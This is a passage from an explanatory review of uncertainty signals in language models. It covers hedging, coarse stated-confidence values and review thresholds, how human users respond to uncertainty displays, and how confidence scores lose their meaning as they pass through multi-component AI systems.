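Hedging did best on average, beating the next-best measure by roughly 10% in both AUROC and ECE. This is encouraging for overseers who have only text, but the comparison probably favours hedging. Tao and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over the whole response, including some brief reasoning, so easily predicted words obscured the probability of the answer itself. The judge, a model that scored the hedging, could also react to other flaws in the response. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to rate these responses as uncertain. Many of them were wrong, which raised the AUROC even though the models had expressed no doubt. Tao and colleagues checked the judge only in a small experiment.

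Accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a model expressed uncertainty. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode was about 15 points less accurate but among the best on all three measures. Results also varied by subject, with AUROC for hedging over 10% higher on mathematics, physics, biology and health than on law, history, philosophy and psychology.

Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved both calibration and ranking on all three measures in the Qwen3 models, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning made calibration worse. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning, and base models tend to be underconfident when they reason before answering.

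### Too few values to set a threshold

Overseers can ask any model to write down its confidence, but models use only a few different values. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify about 870 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used only eight values, from 60% to 98%, and answered exactly 95% more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

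This restricts how many answers an overseer can send for review. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions a day, reviewers have time to check 300, and the model writes only four different values:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Total reviewed if the threshold is just above this value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 150 | 200 |
| 90% | 250 | 450 |
| 95% | 550 | 1,000 |

Reviewers have time for 300 answers, but no confidence threshold selects exactly that many. The overseer can send 200 and leave a third of the reviewers' time unused, or send 450 and overload them. The overseer could also send the 200 answers with the lowest confidence and a random 100 of the 250 marked 90%. If 25 of those 250 are wrong, the random sample will catch about ten errors. Choosing the 100 by a finer score could catch more, but only if the score tends to be lower for the wrong answers in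 that group.

In the SST-2 test, the answers left after rejection were 97.9% accurate at one threshold, which rejected 23.6% of answers, and 98.7% accurate at the next, which rejected 39.7%. Weighting each written digit by its probability produced 630 distinct values, and an overseer could then reach 98% accuracy on the remaining answers by rejecting 28.1%.

The example makes the improvement look larger than it is. At the first threshold, the model had about 14 errors among 664 accepted answers, and 98% accuracy required no more than 13. The 140 answers between the two thresholds contained about seven errors, so randomly rejecting about 24 of them would also have brought the expected accuracy to 98%, with about 26% of all answers rejected.

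Averages over four datasets also suggest that the extra values add only a little information. Digit weighting raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670 and barely changed the ECE, from 0.235 to 0.234. Its main benefit is letting the overseer choose almost any review rate. An overseer without access to token probabilities can instead average the written confidences from four samples, which performed about as well but cost 6.8 times as much as the label alone.

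Sparse scores can also mislead people who compare methods. A common measure is the area under a curve that shows accuracy as the overseer rejects more answers. Agreement between four samples gives only a few points on this curve. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement was the best of five methods, at 0.808, when they joined the points with straight lines, but the worst, at 0.683, when they used steps. By convention the curve ends at perfect accuracy when the overseer rejects everything, so a straight line to that end includes accuracies that no threshold achieves.

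### What people do with the signal

An uncertainty display can affect how much a human overseer checks. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. The participants had university degrees but did not work in medicine, and they could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one stated percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, or words shaded according to their token probabilities.

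| What people saw | Agreed with the model | Were right | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A percentage for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words increased agreement with the model by about six percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. One reason may be that the shading can mark a harmless choice between synonyms and leave a false claim unmarked.

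The step-by-step diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. Those who saw the diagram still searched more often when the model was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), so they weren't trusting every answer. But the group without a display was right about 16 percentage points more often than someone who accepted every answer, who would have been right only half the time. A display that discourages checking could reduce this advantage.

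This experiment can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the score behind it, because the shading used token probabilities and the other two displays used stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues also suspect that the scores were overconfident, in which case no display could have helped much. The increase in agreement only just reached statistical significance, and the study tested many outcomes. Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

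### What other models do with it

A language model can also receive uncertainty as part of its input. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, tested this in November 2026 by giving models written evidence about an image and asking them to classify the image. Each comparison used the same evidence with and without its uncertainty. The uncertainty came from three sources: people who described birds and marked each feature as a guess, probable or definite; a general vision model that scored features of a scene; and classifiers that examined skin lesions.

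Three text-only models had higher macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) in every main comparison when they were given the uncertainty. They gained 2 to 8 percentage points on birds, 0.3 to 9 on skin lesions and 6 to 26 on scenes. Qwen3-32B gained the most, rising from 0.61 to 0.87 on scenes, although that test contained only 80 images. Models that were also given the bird images gained at most about two points, presumably because they could check the features themselves.

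The scores helped because they matched particular pieces of evidence. On scenes, results were 14 to 20 points higher with correctly matched scores than with mismatched ones. A system that passes uncertainty along therefore has to keep each score attached to its claim, which a single percentage for a long document doesn't do.

Chatterjee and colleagues also found that uncertainty in the evidence helped predict whether the final classification was right, but did not correlate with the entropy of the model that made the classification. Passing the uncertainty scores to that model could correct its decision without lowering its entropy. An overseer who reads only the final model's token probabilities can therefore miss uncertainty that an earlier component recorded.

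### How a signal loses its meaning along a chain

Many products combine a language model with search, automated checks and human review. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens to uncertainty as it passes between such components. The survey tracks what an uncertainty signal is about, what decision it supports, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it, any of which can change while the signal stays the same.

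One of their examples is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether they can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor. With some invented details, the signal could go wrong as follows:

1. The search component finds rules for employees but little about contractors, and records poor coverage.
2. The model drafts an answer from those rules with an average token probability of 0.93, which measures how predictable the wording is given the text it received.
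3. A program replaces every score above 0.90 with the label "high confidence".
4. A second model checks the draft against the same rules and approves it.
5. The employee reads "verified, high confidence" as the chance that the purchase is allowed.
6. An auditor later counts the label as evidence that the assistant is reliable.

The 0.93 did not measure the chance that the purchase was allowed, even if every component worked as designed. The first step did not pass on the most useful warning, which was the poor coverage. The label also doesn't distinguish 0.91 from 0.99, so nobody can raise the threshold later without the original scores.

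When a model works through a long chain of steps, showing the user only its confidence in the last step would be misleading, because earlier errors can also make the answer wrong. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the final answer has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being right. This product is only a rough guide, since real errors may occur together and a later step may correct an earlier one.

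Retries can also distort a score. If a system keeps generating answers until one scores above 0.90, some will pass because their scores happened to be too high. Answers accepted after retries may therefore be right less often than those that pass on the first attempt, so an overseer should measure their accuracy separately.

A program that combines scores also needs them to behave like probabilities. For example, the confidence that two claims are both true should never exceed the confidence in either one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tests whether confidence estimates follow such rules and reports that widely used methods systematically fail, even when they appear well calibrated.

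To limit these losses, a system can store the original score with the name of the readout, the claim it refers to, and the versions of the model and prompt. The overseer can then compare stored scores with the relevant outcome, in this example whether the purchase was allowed. A human reviewer at the end can't make this comparison if an earlier component has discarded the score.
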